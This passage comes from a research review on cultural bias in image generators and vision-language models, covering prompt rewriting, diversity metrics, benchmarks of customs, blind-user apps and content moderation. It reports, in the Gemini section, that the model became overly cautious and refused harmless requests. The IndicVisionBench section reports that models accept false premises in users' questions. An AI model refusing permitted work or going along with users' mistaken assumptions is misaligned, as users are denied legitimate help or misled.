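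In other models, the language of the prompt has too much influence instead of too little. *SoS* (2026), which tested seven models in 14 languages, found that language alone can trigger stereotyped pictures. One model put trees, often in snowy forests, in more than 68 per cent of its pictures for Finnish prompts. Another put saris in over 16 per cent of those for Hindi prompts.

Boogu's model may behave differently because it uses a strong language model to process prompts. If the language model represents a Chinese sentence and its English translation in nearly the same way, the image model will apply the same default to both. This is a guess, but if it is right, a language model that is better at matching sentences across languages can also carry a Western default into every language.

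### The hidden rewriting step

In many commercial systems, a language model expands, translates or otherwise edits the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Developers have good reason to do this, since image models work best with detailed descriptions. On one general test with Chinese prompts, Boogu's base model scored 51.0 out of 100 without its reasoning and rewriting step and 53.6 with it. But users of commercial systems typically cannot turn this step off, and they can see the edited prompt only through the API, not on the website.

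Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (September 2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined what this step adds. Some of their examples are:

| System | User's request | Details in the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | an opposition politician in Australia | the Sydney Opera House, and a koala in a eucalyptus tree |
| DALL-E 3 | a person doing sports in Egypt | a run along the Nile, with pyramids in the background |
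| GPT-Image-1.5 | a lawyer in Finland | snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| Imagen 4 | a couple | a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset |
| DALL-E 3 | a family | an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children |

An image model given the first of these prompts would have to draw the koala to follow it. Anyone who saw only the picture might blame the image model or its training data.

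Researchers from 12 national backgrounds helped to write 280 English prompts for everyday situations, such as "a living room". The prompts cover 14 areas, including housing, work, religion and policing, with 20 prompts in each. The team submitted each prompt once in English with no place, and also in local languages with the place added, for example "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The study covers 15 languages in 31 combinations of language and place (Switzerland appears in German, French and Italian), which gives 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts.

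The team sent all the prompts to three systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They had also planned to test xAI's system, but xAI stopped returning the rewritten prompts around March 2026.

### How heavily the rewriter marks a place

The first measure compares the rewritten prompt for a place with the rewritten prompt for the same situation and no place. A program turns both texts into embeddings, $e_{\text{place}}$ and $e_{\text{none}}$, and calculates

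$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{none}}, e_{\text{place}})$$

A score near zero means naming the place hardly changed the text. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, prompted in Finnish, had the highest (up to 0.47), and places in the Middle East and North Africa also scored high.

Urman and colleagues point out that a high score is not a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. They are concerned that the rewriters treat prompts that name the United States almost the same as prompts that name no place. Language may explain part of the ranking, however, because the prompts for the United States and the United Kingdom were in English, like those with no place, whereas the Finnish prompts were also translated.

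### How narrow the vocabulary is

The second measure deals with repetition. The team collected the words that each rewriter had added, removed the names of places, and used a standard formula to find the words that were common for one place but rare for the others. It then calculated two proportions. Prevalence, $P$, is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread, $S$, is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The flattening score is their average:

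$$F = \frac{P + S}{2}$$

Swiss and Finnish prompts scored highest. Only 15 to 22 per cent of their added vocabulary was distinctive, but 77 to 96 per cent of the prompts contained at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". The rewriters put these words into scenes about advertising and politics as well as holidays. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

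The formula takes an ordinary average of the two proportions, so a very high spread can make up for a low prevalence. The team intended the opposite. They say that flattening requires both proportions to be high, and that they chose the average to penalise an imbalance between them. A place with $P = 0.18$ and $S = 0.90$ scores 0.54, ahead of one with $P = 0.40$ and $S = 0.50$, which scores 0.45. The geometric mean, $\sqrt{PS}$, would reverse the order, giving 0.40 and 0.45. The spread figures are therefore more informative than the ranking. If nearly every Swiss scene includes a chalet, snow or the Alps, the rewriter is adding them whether or not they suit the subject.

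The results also suggest that models depict some Western cultures this way. In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) report that, across 396 generated pictures of 12 countries, models used political symbols, such as flags and government buildings, mainly for the United States and the United Kingdom. The models more often depicted other countries, including European ones, with traditional clothing and religious architecture. This pattern fits the Swiss and Finnish results but not the German ones. With only 33 pictures per country, it is uncertain where any single country falls.

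### How stereotypical it is

In the third step, Urman and colleagues read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they matched stereotypes. Mexico's included "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus", Egypt's "pyramid" and "sphinx", and Saudi Arabia's "desert" and "thobe", a long robe. The American list also had stereotypes, such as "suburban", "baseball" and "eagle", but the rewriters used them less.

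This step is a judgement rather than a score, and the team does not claim to speak for the places in the study. A list of words also cannot show whether each use was appropriate. A sari is a sensible choice for many Indian weddings but not for every Indian office. Coverage is also uneven, because Cameroon is the only country from sub-Saharan Africa.

DALL-E 3 refused 72 per cent of the Chinese-language political prompts about mainland China and half of the Russian-language ones about Russia, compared with under 17 per cent for the English-speaking places. Imagen 4 refused none. Refused requests have no rewritten prompt, so the three measures exclude them.

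### Does the rewriting cause the stereotypes?

An image model might draw Union Jacks for British prompts even without a rewriter. To find out, Urman and colleagues took the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions and gave both to two open models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They used the English prompts for four places and kept every other setting the same. A vision-language model then described each picture, and the team counted the words in the descriptions. These are some of the results for FLUX.2-dev:

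| Place | Word in the description | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| Australia | desert | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta (a long, loose shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

Since only the prompts differed, the rewriting must have caused these increases. SDXL showed the same pattern for the United Kingdom, where "union" rose from 2.2 to 18.2 per cent.

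India was a partial exception. The image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and rewriting the prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. It also reduced the share of descriptions of SDXL's Indian pictures that included "unpaved" from 6.7 per cent to zero. The rewriter may have replaced a stereotype of poverty with a tourist stereotype.

The study's measurements of the pictures in this experiment are weaker evidence than its word counts, because they have two problems that the word counts do not. Rewriting moved the pictures further from those generated with no place named, but in FLUX.2-dev it did so most for the United States and least for India, so much of the shift must come from added detail of all kinds. Some of the flattening scores for the pictures exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two proportions.

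It is less certain how far the result extends. All the rewritten prompts in the experiment came from one language model, gpt-5.4-nano, which the team chose partly for its low cost. In a follow-up on Switzerland, one of the most flattened places, rewriting added lederhosen and fondue. Across the three commercial systems, 33 to 46 per cent of the distinctive words in the picture descriptions were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. Rewriting is therefore a source of stereotypes, but probably not the only one.

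### Measuring variety within a country

A model could avoid stereotypes such as sombreros and still draw the same Mexican house every time. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, February 2026) measured this sameness in four open models (FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion). Each model made 250 pictures of each of ten things, such as a house, a car or a stove, in each of 16 countries, which came to 160,000 pictures in all.

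Language models first wrote questions about each object and its background, with a list of possible answers, such as the kinds of road that might be visible. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the questions for every picture. It also rated how wealthy the scene looked and how well maintained the object was, both from 1 to 5. If a question has $k$ possible answers and a share $p_i$ of the pictures gets answer $i$, the diversity score is

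$$D = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{k - 1}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

The term $e^H$ is the effective number of different answers. The Vendi score calculates an effective number in a similar way, but from visual similarities. $D$ is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the pictures of houses in one country get a wealth rating of 2 and the rest get a 3. Then $H$ is 0.61, $e^H$ is 1.84 and $D$ is 0.21. A country with 70 per cent of its pictures rated 5 and the rest rated 4 gets the same score, although its houses are shown as much wealthier. Basu and colleagues therefore report the average rating as well.

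Generated images of India, Nigeria and Colombia had an average wealth rating of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The road was dirt or gravel in 77 per cent of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, and paved in 85 per cent of the pictures of cars in the United States. In one model's images, 99 per cent of Egyptian houses were made of stone.

The team calls the wealth ratings evidence of bias, but Nigeria really is poorer than Japan, so a lower average is not enough to show that. They would need to know how wealthy a representative set of Nigerian streets looks. They did run *GeoDiv* on the real photos in GeoDE:

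| Diversity score | Generated pictures | GeoDE photos |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the object | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Background | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Maintenance | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Objects in GeoDE's real photographs varied more in appearance, and especially in condition, than those in the generated pictures. GeoDE's wealth ratings, however, were only slightly more diverse. This weakens the complaint that models show too narrow a range of wealth, although GeoDE probably leaves out the poorest homes.

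Newer models did not produce more varied images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.51 for variety in the appearance of objects, and version 3.5 scored 0.40. FLUX.1 made the wealthiest-looking images but scored only 0.15 for variety in maintenance, because almost everything it drew was in excellent condition.

Gemini's answers about objects and backgrounds matched the majority of human raters 86 per cent of the time. Its wealth ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with those of people from the countries concerned. But the team could not find raters in Nigeria, one of the three countries rated poorest, so nobody from there checked Gemini's ratings for that country.

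### What people noticed

*GeoDiv* can count stone houses but cannot measure whether a picture feels wrong to someone who lives in the place it shows. In the third part of *Back to the Communities*, after the workshops, Gemini made 312 pictures of subjects such as breakfasts, birthdays and families in eight countries. One researcher from each country, together with two or three compatriots, rated the pictures of that country. They found stereotypes in nearly 75 per cent of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning.

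The pictures of Irish birthday parties included St Patrick's Day items such as leprechaun hats and shamrocks, and many of the Irish family pictures included alcohol. The group laughed about the pints of Guinness and gave the family pictures fairly positive emotional ratings, but in their comments they also described the drinking as small insults that add up. People living outside Ireland reacted more strongly because they had heard the same jokes abroad.

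Image generators gave Ugandan raters pictures of grass-thatched huts even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. The raters called 60 per cent of their pictures demeaning and worried about the effect on tourism. Swiss raters found a stereotype in every picture of Switzerland but called none demeaning, since their own tourist industry promotes the same image. Counting stereotypes alone would therefore make Switzerland look like the worse case.

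One picture of a Swiss person showed Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss raters scored its coherence at 5 and 4 out of 5, and the only German-speaking one gave it a 1. The average of 3.3 would hide the objection of the rater most likely to notice the mistake. The error may have started in a rewritten prompt. Urman and colleagues later found "lederhosen" among the ten most distinctive words that Imagen 4's rewriter added for Switzerland in both French and Italian.

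Agreement within the groups was often poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the Pakistani group averaged 0.53 and the Nigerian group −0.06. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one picture demeaning, while the two men liked it. Some reactions were also hard to explain. A workshop participant from Switzerland called the pictures "kind of off" but could not say why.

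The percentages are also rough because the groups were small and made up of the researchers and people they could easily recruit, and because all the prompts were in English. Gemini also returned suspiciously similar pictures for similar requests made close together, so the 312 pictures may represent far fewer independent attempts.

*Exposing Blindspots* found a similar mismatch between automatic scores and local opinion. Models edited a picture five times in a row to make it represent a given country. An automatic score for how well the picture matched the text stayed flat or rose slightly, but ratings by people from the country fell sharply because the edits gradually removed details of setting and period. A user who keeps asking for a more Kenyan picture may therefore get a less convincing one without any drop in the developer's usual score.

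### Gemini's correction in the wrong place

In February 2024, Google added a feature to Gemini that could make pictures of people. Users soon found that some were historically inaccurate, including pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google paused Gemini's ability to depict people within three weeks of the launch. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive".

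Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Raghavan gave. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so the model overcompensated. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests.

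The tuning had a reasonable aim. If thousands of people ask for "a doctor" and all get a white man, a developer should probably correct that. Google's mistake was to apply the same correction to prompts that already specified whom to show. In his post, Raghavan distinguishes a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" from an open one, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation 'wrong'*. He also writes that Google does not want Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

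Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better testing before launches. Google resumed generating pictures of people that August with a newer model, Imagen 3. A Google product director quoted by Quartz credited technical improvements, better tests and clear product principles.

### Aims that conflict

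A developer could want a generator to be historically accurate, show things as often as they occur, offer variety, or do what the user asked. No single setting achieves all of these. If a user asks for German soldiers in 1943, accuracy rules out most of the variety that would suit a request for "a soldier".

Realistic frequencies and variety also conflict. Suppose that 70 per cent of the weddings in a country are of one kind, 20 per cent of another and 10 per cent of a third. A generator that matched these proportions exactly would score only 0.61 for diversity on *GeoDiv*'s formula. To score 1, it would have to show each kind equally often, so the rarest would appear more than three times as often as it does in reality. Basu and colleagues chose the full range of living conditions as their ideal for the sake of inclusivity. That choice is defensible, but it means a low score is not by itself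 evidence of an inaccurate portrayal. However, matching real frequencies can reproduce past exclusion, as it can with occupations.

An image generator can show variety within one picture or across many. DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt describes a family with three children of different ethnic backgrounds. Such families exist, but the members of most families look more alike. Varying the families from one picture to the next would be more realistic, although a user who asked for only one picture would not see the variety.

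Most prompts are too short to specify what the user wants, so following them is less simple than it sounds. *Boogu-Image-0.1* proposes that a prompt rewriter should be "a translator, not an enhancer", resolving ambiguous prompts and leaving clear ones essentially unchanged. Under that rule, the rewriter would have no reason to add a koala to the Australian politician. The rule is less helpful for "a traditional breakfast", which the Boogu team itself gives as an example of a request whose meaning varies by region.

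It seems sensible to follow the prompt and the historical record where they settle a detail, and to apply variety or realistic frequencies only to the rest. For those remaining details, participants in the workshops for *Back to the Communities* suggested that a system could offer several pictures from different settings or take the user's location into account. Location is only a hint, since someone in Mumbai may well want a picture of bacon and eggs, but several pictures would let the user choose.

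These suggestions work only if the model can draw the alternatives. One participant from Myanmar had used precise descriptions to request pictures of Rohingya culture from almost every AI platform, but the faces and objects looked nothing like Rohingya ones. For such cases, participants proposed that the system display a notice that it lacks enough knowledge and decline to draw a substitute.

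## Can models tell what a custom means, and what happens when they cannot?

Many Japanese people would be offended if a guest at a celebration gave the host a ceramic plate decorated with four koi, because *shi*, a word for "four", sounds the same as the word for "death". A plate with three koi would cause no offence. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) uses these two plates to show the difference between naming an object and knowing what it signifies. A model that labels both pictures "plate" is correct, but the label does not distinguish the offensive gift from the acceptable one.

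To tell the plates apart, a model has to count the fish, connect the number with Japan and with gifts, and then apply a custom that the picture does not show. Dollar Street and GeoDE test only whether a model can name the object, so a high score on them does not show whether it can do this.

### Film scenes from four regions

*Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR, an early test of this kind. It has 328 images, mostly stills from films and television series, and 886 questions with four possible answers each. People familiar with each region wrote the questions. One question is why a person in a crowd looks so happy. The answer is that two other people in the picture are getting married, which a viewer has to work out from their clothes and the guests' faces.

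The team tested two models of the time, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, after training them on similar questions about mainly Western films. It also gave 40 questions from each region to people living in the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Region shown | VisualBERT | ViLBERT | People in the UK and US |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 64.4% | 67.3% | 91.2% |
| South Asia | 54.9% | 63.6% | 93.0% |
| Africa | 47.5% | 59.7% | 87.9% |
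| East Asia | 45.5% | 50.2% | 83.1% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent. A model given the questions without the pictures scored between 33 and 37 per cent in every region, so the wording did not make one region's questions much easier than another's.

The people did about as well on South Asian scenes as on Western ones, and 8 points worse on East Asian ones. VisualBERT did 19 points worse on East Asian scenes than on Western ones. With only 40 questions per region, the small differences between the human scores mean little, but people clearly coped better with unfamiliar scenes than the models did. For example, someone who has never been to a Chinese wedding can still guess that the woman in red with a cloth over her face is the bride.

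VisualBERT's accuracy gaps were largest for the subjects where customs differ most. For weddings, religion and festivals, it was 8 to 24 points less accurate on non-Western scenes than on Western ones, while for parties, restaurants and students the difference was about 1 point. Scenes with customers also had a large gap, perhaps because customers in the Asian films often bought from street traders, while those in the Western films were in supermarkets and restaurants. These figures are rough, since a subject needed only ten images per region to be included.

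Yin and colleagues also wrote some easier questions, such as what a person is wearing, to find out whether VisualBERT could at least recognise what was in the pictures. They conclude that it did so about equally well everywhere, which is a little generous:

| Gap between the West and | Plain recognition | Questions that need reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 6.4 points | 16.1 points |
| Africa | 9.1 points | 26.3 points |
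| South Asia | 10.8 points | 14.2 points |

The gaps in plain recognition are smaller but not negligible, and for South Asia the two kinds of question hardly differ. Each region had only 16 to 26 of the easier questions, so a single answer could change a score by about 5 points. The African images also came mainly from East Africa. Both models are long obsolete, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

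### Matched pictures of customs

NormViz, from September 2026, tests models on cases like the koi example, using 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, including Japan, Kenya, Peru and Vietnam. Yerukola and colleagues took written descriptions of customs from three earlier collections and kept those that a picture could show, such as the rule against leaving chopsticks standing in food, while dropping others, such as "Remain humble". For each custom, GPT-4o described a scene that follows or breaks it and a similar scene that does neither.

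Google's Imagen 3 generated most of the scenes. For other pairs, a second Google model changed one detail of a picture, such as by turning a red envelope yellow. Only 7.2 per cent of the pairs are real photos from DataComp. Because image generators produce stereotypes of their own, people from each country checked the pairs. The team kept a pair only if most of its judges agreed on the right answers. About 61 per cent of the candidates failed this or another check.

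A model sees one picture at a time, along with the name of the country, and decides whether the behaviour is culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed in $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3}$ of the pairs, or about 11 per cent. Since 63.7 per cent of the pairs combine a significant picture with a neutral one, tossing a coin between those two answers would do slightly better:

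$$0.637 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.16$$

The right answers always differ within a pair. A model that overlooks the fourth fish and gives both plates the same answer therefore gets no credit, even though it classified one of them correctly.

The team tested 21 models. To find out what was holding them back, it also gave them a written description of each scene, first with the picture and then instead of it. These are some of the results:

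| Pairs classified correctly | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.5% | 37.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash did best with the pictures alone, but it scored only about 9 points above random guessing, and GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

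Replacing the picture with text raised the best score to 45.3 per cent, which still leaves more than half of the pairs wrong. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that the models find it harder to judge whether behaviour is acceptable than to recognise what is happening. They rightly treat the scores with descriptions as generous upper limits. A description such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" makes the task easier, because it picks out the one detail that matters and leaves out the rest of the table.

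The scores may also be low because "significant" and "neutral" are hard to separate. A model that calls eating with chopsticks culturally significant in Japan may know the custom but use a different threshold for "significant". Nearly two thirds of the pairs depend on this distinction.

This doesn't excuse the results for offensive behaviour, where the category is clearer and mistakes matter more. The team scored the models on single pictures using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100. The three models it examined most closely scored 58 to 67 on customs that people follow, but only 14 to 54 on behaviour that people should avoid. A traveller who relied on such a model to avoid giving offence would often get no warning.

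The models did worst on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and better on Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil. Some country scores are more reliable than others. Vietnam has 410 pairs and the United States only 92, so at an accuracy of 25 per cent, the margin of error would be about 4 points for Vietnam and 9 for the United States. The models also did worse on the real photos than on the generated pictures, so the overall scores may overstate their ability.

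### Learning customs from generated pictures

Yerukola and colleagues then tried to teach models what they were missing. They took customs from CANDLE, a database of cultural knowledge extracted from web text, and removed those that appear in the test. Stable Diffusion 3 drew scenes of the remaining customs, and GPT-4o explained what each picture shows and how people in the custom's country would regard it. This produced about 64,000 training examples without any new photographs, though nobody from those countries checked them.

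After fine-tuning on these examples, Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model, classified 27.7 per cent of pairs correctly, up from 14.9 per cent. A version with twice as many parameters improved from 19.6 to 26.7 per cent. Both fine-tuned models scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash.

The training customs were different from the tested ones, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. Part of what they learned was probably how the test uses its three categories. The 4B model's F1 score for neutral pictures rose from 41.3 to 62.6, while its score for customs that people follow barely changed (59.7 to 60.5). But its score for offensive behaviour also rose, from 12.1 to 29.8, which is harder to explain as learning how the categories are used.

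The 4B model gained most in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, by 15 to 25 points, compared with 8 to 11 in Europe. It lost 11.5 points in Argentina. On real photos, its F1 score rose only from 28.2 to 36.4, so an app that interprets its users' own pictures would benefit less than the headline result suggests.

### Festivals and emergencies

A large fire at night with people around it could be a celebration or a disaster. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Alibaba 77 pictures of fires: 30 from Western festivals, 37 from non-Western traditions and 10 from emergencies such as wildfires. The averages below are calculated from the individual models' scores.

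| Festival | Where | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man | United States | 84% | 60–100% |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 64% | 0–100% |
| Guy Fawkes Night | Britain | 41% | 0–100% |
| Lewes Bonfire | England | 31% | 0–70% |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 21% | 0–43% |
| Sadeh | Iran | 2% | 0–14% |
| Samhuinn | Scotland | 2% | 0–10% |
| Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people | China | 0% | 0% |

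Yu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards Western festivals. Fame on the English-language web seems a better explanation, because the models did as badly on Scotland's Samhuinn as on Iran's Sadeh. But the individual scores are unreliable. Every score for Guy Fawkes Night is a multiple of a third, which suggests the festival had only three pictures. The study also includes an example in which GPT-4o correctly names Huobajie, but the results table gives GPT-4o zero for that festival.

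Some models misidentified emergencies as celebrations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified one as Las Fallas, and both of Cohere's models chose Guy Fawkes Night. The nine models got about 10 of 90 answers about emergencies wrong, while GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of theirs right.

The prompt encouraged these mistakes by asking the models to identify "the cultural event or tradition shown in this image", so a correct answer about a wildfire had to contradict the question. The team chose this wording as a stress test and acknowledges that a neutral question such as "What is shown in this image?" might give different results. The experiment therefore raises only a possible danger to public safety, and it did not involve a fire service or any other working warning system.

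### Differences within India

Tests that treat a country as a single culture can't show whether a model knows some of its regions better than others. For *DRISHTIKON*, Maji, Kumar and colleagues (2025) wrote picture questions about festivals, food, clothes and other subjects from all 28 Indian states and eight union territories. The 13 models they tested tended to do better on Kerala, Gujarat and West Bengal than on Mizoram, Lakshadweep, and Dadra and Nagar Haveli. The researchers suggest that the first three appear more often in the media, and so in the training data.

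The collection's 64,000 or so items are roughly 4,300 questions, each in 15 languages. The places with the least coverage had only about 20 original questions, plus 60 variations on them. A low score for Lakshadweep therefore depends on a few dozen facts about the islands.

*IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing understanding. It includes about 4,000 Indian pictures with several kinds of English questions. One kind contains a false assumption. For example, a question might ask why people in Punjab hold a boat race that takes place in Kerala. To score well, the model has to reject the premise.

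| Model | Multiple choice | Long answers (out of 10) | False assumptions (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 9.30 | 5.79 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 8.75 | 2.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% | 8.55 | 2.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87% | 8.56 | 1.50 |
| Chitrarth-1 (designed for Indian languages) | 81% | 7.53 | 0.03 |

The last column may partly measure a habit of agreeing with the user. A model could be able to answer where the boat race takes place and still accept a question that assumes the wrong location. Questions with false assumptions about subjects unrelated to culture would help separate this habit from a lack of cultural knowledge, but the test has none. Either way, a tourist with a mistaken idea about a ceremony would probably be more convinced of it after asking the model.

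Gemini's lead should be treated with some caution because Gemini models drafted the questions, although people corrected them. The ordinary questions also contained many clues to their answers. On a smaller set, Gemini scored 4.14 out of 10 for short English answers without seeing the pictures and 8.22 with them.

Gemini did consistently worse on pictures from Odisha, the eastern state where most people speak Odia, whatever the language of the question. The language also affected its score on false assumptions, which was 5.79 in English but 2.73 in Telugu, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

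Image search can also favour a few parts of India. *IndicFairFace* (2026) examined the 500 pictures that several vision-language models ranked highest as Indian faces. About 45 to 50 per cent came from Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat. These five places have about a third of India's people, so as a group they were moderately over-represented, but Puducherry has only about one in a thousand. The experiment used a prepared set of faces, so users of a public search engine may not get the same results.

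### Descriptions for blind users

Blind people who use apps to describe their surroundings have encountered cultural errors in daily life. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind or low-vision people in the United States in September and October 2023. One participant had a T-shirt with a picture of a crowned Apsara, a figure from Cambodian dance. Microsoft's Seeing AI app described the picture as an animal.

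The participant knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it, so they rejected the app's answer. Someone checking an unfamiliar shirt would have had less reason to doubt the app, and might have avoided wearing the shirt or described it wrongly to other people.

Other participants had trouble with text and barcodes. One could not read Korean with either of two apps. Another wanted to read the English half of a Quran printed in Arabic and English, but Seeing AI missed the English too, apparently because of the Arabic beside it. A third bought a drink from a Mexican grocery, spent about six minutes finding the barcode, and then learned that the app did not recognise the product. The app's product database probably had few Mexican imports, so a better vision model would not have fixed the problem.

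Interviews like these show that such errors happen, but not how often. *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues, 2024) provides some reassurance. The researchers paid people from many backgrounds to search VizWiz, a collection of photos taken by blind people, for pictures related to their own cultures. They found 324 pictures linked to 60 cultures. Raters judged captions for 100 of these pictures and found more than 90 per cent of those by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate. For two older models, more than half of the captions were inaccurate.

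A caption can be accurate and still leave out cultural details that matter. "A woman wearing a crown" would correctly describe the Apsara, but it would not explain why a Cambodian might want the shirt. The raters preferred human captions that included cultural details to the captions of every model. Human captions often lack such details too. More than 96 per cent of the people who searched VizWiz suggested cultural additions to its original captions.

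The better models still struggled with foreign money, historical figures and paintings. For example, they confused banknotes from Bahrain, Jordan and Egypt. A Bahraini dinar is worth more than a hundred Egyptian pounds, so a blind shopper who trusted such a description could lose a lot of money. Karamolegkou and colleagues found these errors in a test and do not report that anyone lost money because of them.

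### Photos removed from Instagram

Moderation software has to apply the same rules to pictures from everywhere. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), interviewees said that moderation on this scale cannot consider enough context, and one said that automated tools "flatten behaviors". *Think Outside the Data* (2025) cites earlier studies in which companies wrongly removed culturally legitimate posts from the Global South. Much of this research concerns text in languages with little training data, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

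The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) gives a detailed account of a case involving a photo. The board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024 an Instagram user, apparently a visitor to Namibia, posted a photo of two bare-breasted women in traditional Himba dress. The caption named the Himba. Meta's automated classifier for nudity and pornography removed the post, and a human reviewer upheld the removal when the user appealed.

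The same classifier flagged a video of a Himba dance, and a human reviewer then removed it. In June 2025, the board overturned both decisions. It found that nudity is an accepted part of Himba custom, and that the women appeared to know someone was photographing or filming them.

The classifier read the photo correctly. Meta's public rules banned visible female nipples, with exceptions for situations such as breastfeeding and protest but none for custom, so even a model that understood Himba dress perfectly would have had to remove the photo. Meta's internal guidelines did allow some pictures of Indigenous nudity, but only specialist teams could apply them, and neither Himba post reached those teams before its removal.

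Specialist review did not guarantee a good decision either. Meta allowed a German newspaper to keep a picture of a bare-breasted woman with an article about parenting in a Mayan village. The picture appears to show a Karo woman from Ethiopia. Meta's experts had confirmed that nudity was customary among the people in the picture, but the article was about the Maya, who have no such tradition. Most of the board thought that Meta should have removed the post, while a minority considered the picture a minor mistake.

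The Oversight Board recommended that Meta add a public exception for Indigenous customs but still have specialist teams apply it. In *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), Meta agreed to restore the two Himba posts. As of August 2025, it was still assessing whether the public exception was feasible.

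## What narrows the gaps, and what does it cost?

Meta could have kept the Himba photos on Instagram by changing a rule rather than its classifier. But a model trained on hardly any pictures of charcoal stoves needs different pictures or different training. Some of these changes are fairly cheap because they reuse what is already on the web. Developers can filter captions differently, translate them or give rare languages more weight. They can also limit a prompt rewriter's changes, or train a finished model on examples of customs. None of these methods adds real photos of homes and streets that don't yet appear online.

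### Training on GeoDE

Ramaswamy and colleagues used GeoDE for training as well as testing. They took a network that had learned visual features from unlabelled Flickr photos and trained only its last layer. They trained one version on 38,353 ImageNet pictures of the kinds of object in GeoDE, and another on 29,820 GeoDE photos and 8,533 ImageNet pictures. Both versions used the same number of pictures, so a larger training set cannot explain any improvement.

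On GeoDE's own test photos, accuracy rose from 62.7 to 86.7 per cent for Africa and from 69.9 to 90.0 per cent for Europe. Some of that gain may only reflect the fact that the training and test photos followed the same instructions. Dollar Street is a stricter test, because its photographers worked for a different project:

| Dollar Street photos from | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
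| Africa | 45% | 55% |
| Asia | 58% | 68% |
| The Americas | 64% | 74% |
| Europe | 75% | 80% |

Accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent on African photos and from 75 to 80 per cent on European ones, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to 25. But the error rate fell by about the same proportion for both regions, by 18 per cent for Africa (from 55 to 45 per cent) and by 20 per cent for Europe (from 25 to 20 per cent). The model's error rate was still more than twice as high on African photos as on European ones.

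Accuracy rose from 36 to 63 per cent for light fixtures and from 19 to 36 per cent for cleaning equipment, but fell from 76 to 68 per cent for dustbins and from 89 to 85 per cent for stoves. GeoDE's narrow definition of a stove, which excludes those that burn wood or charcoal, may have contributed to that last drop.

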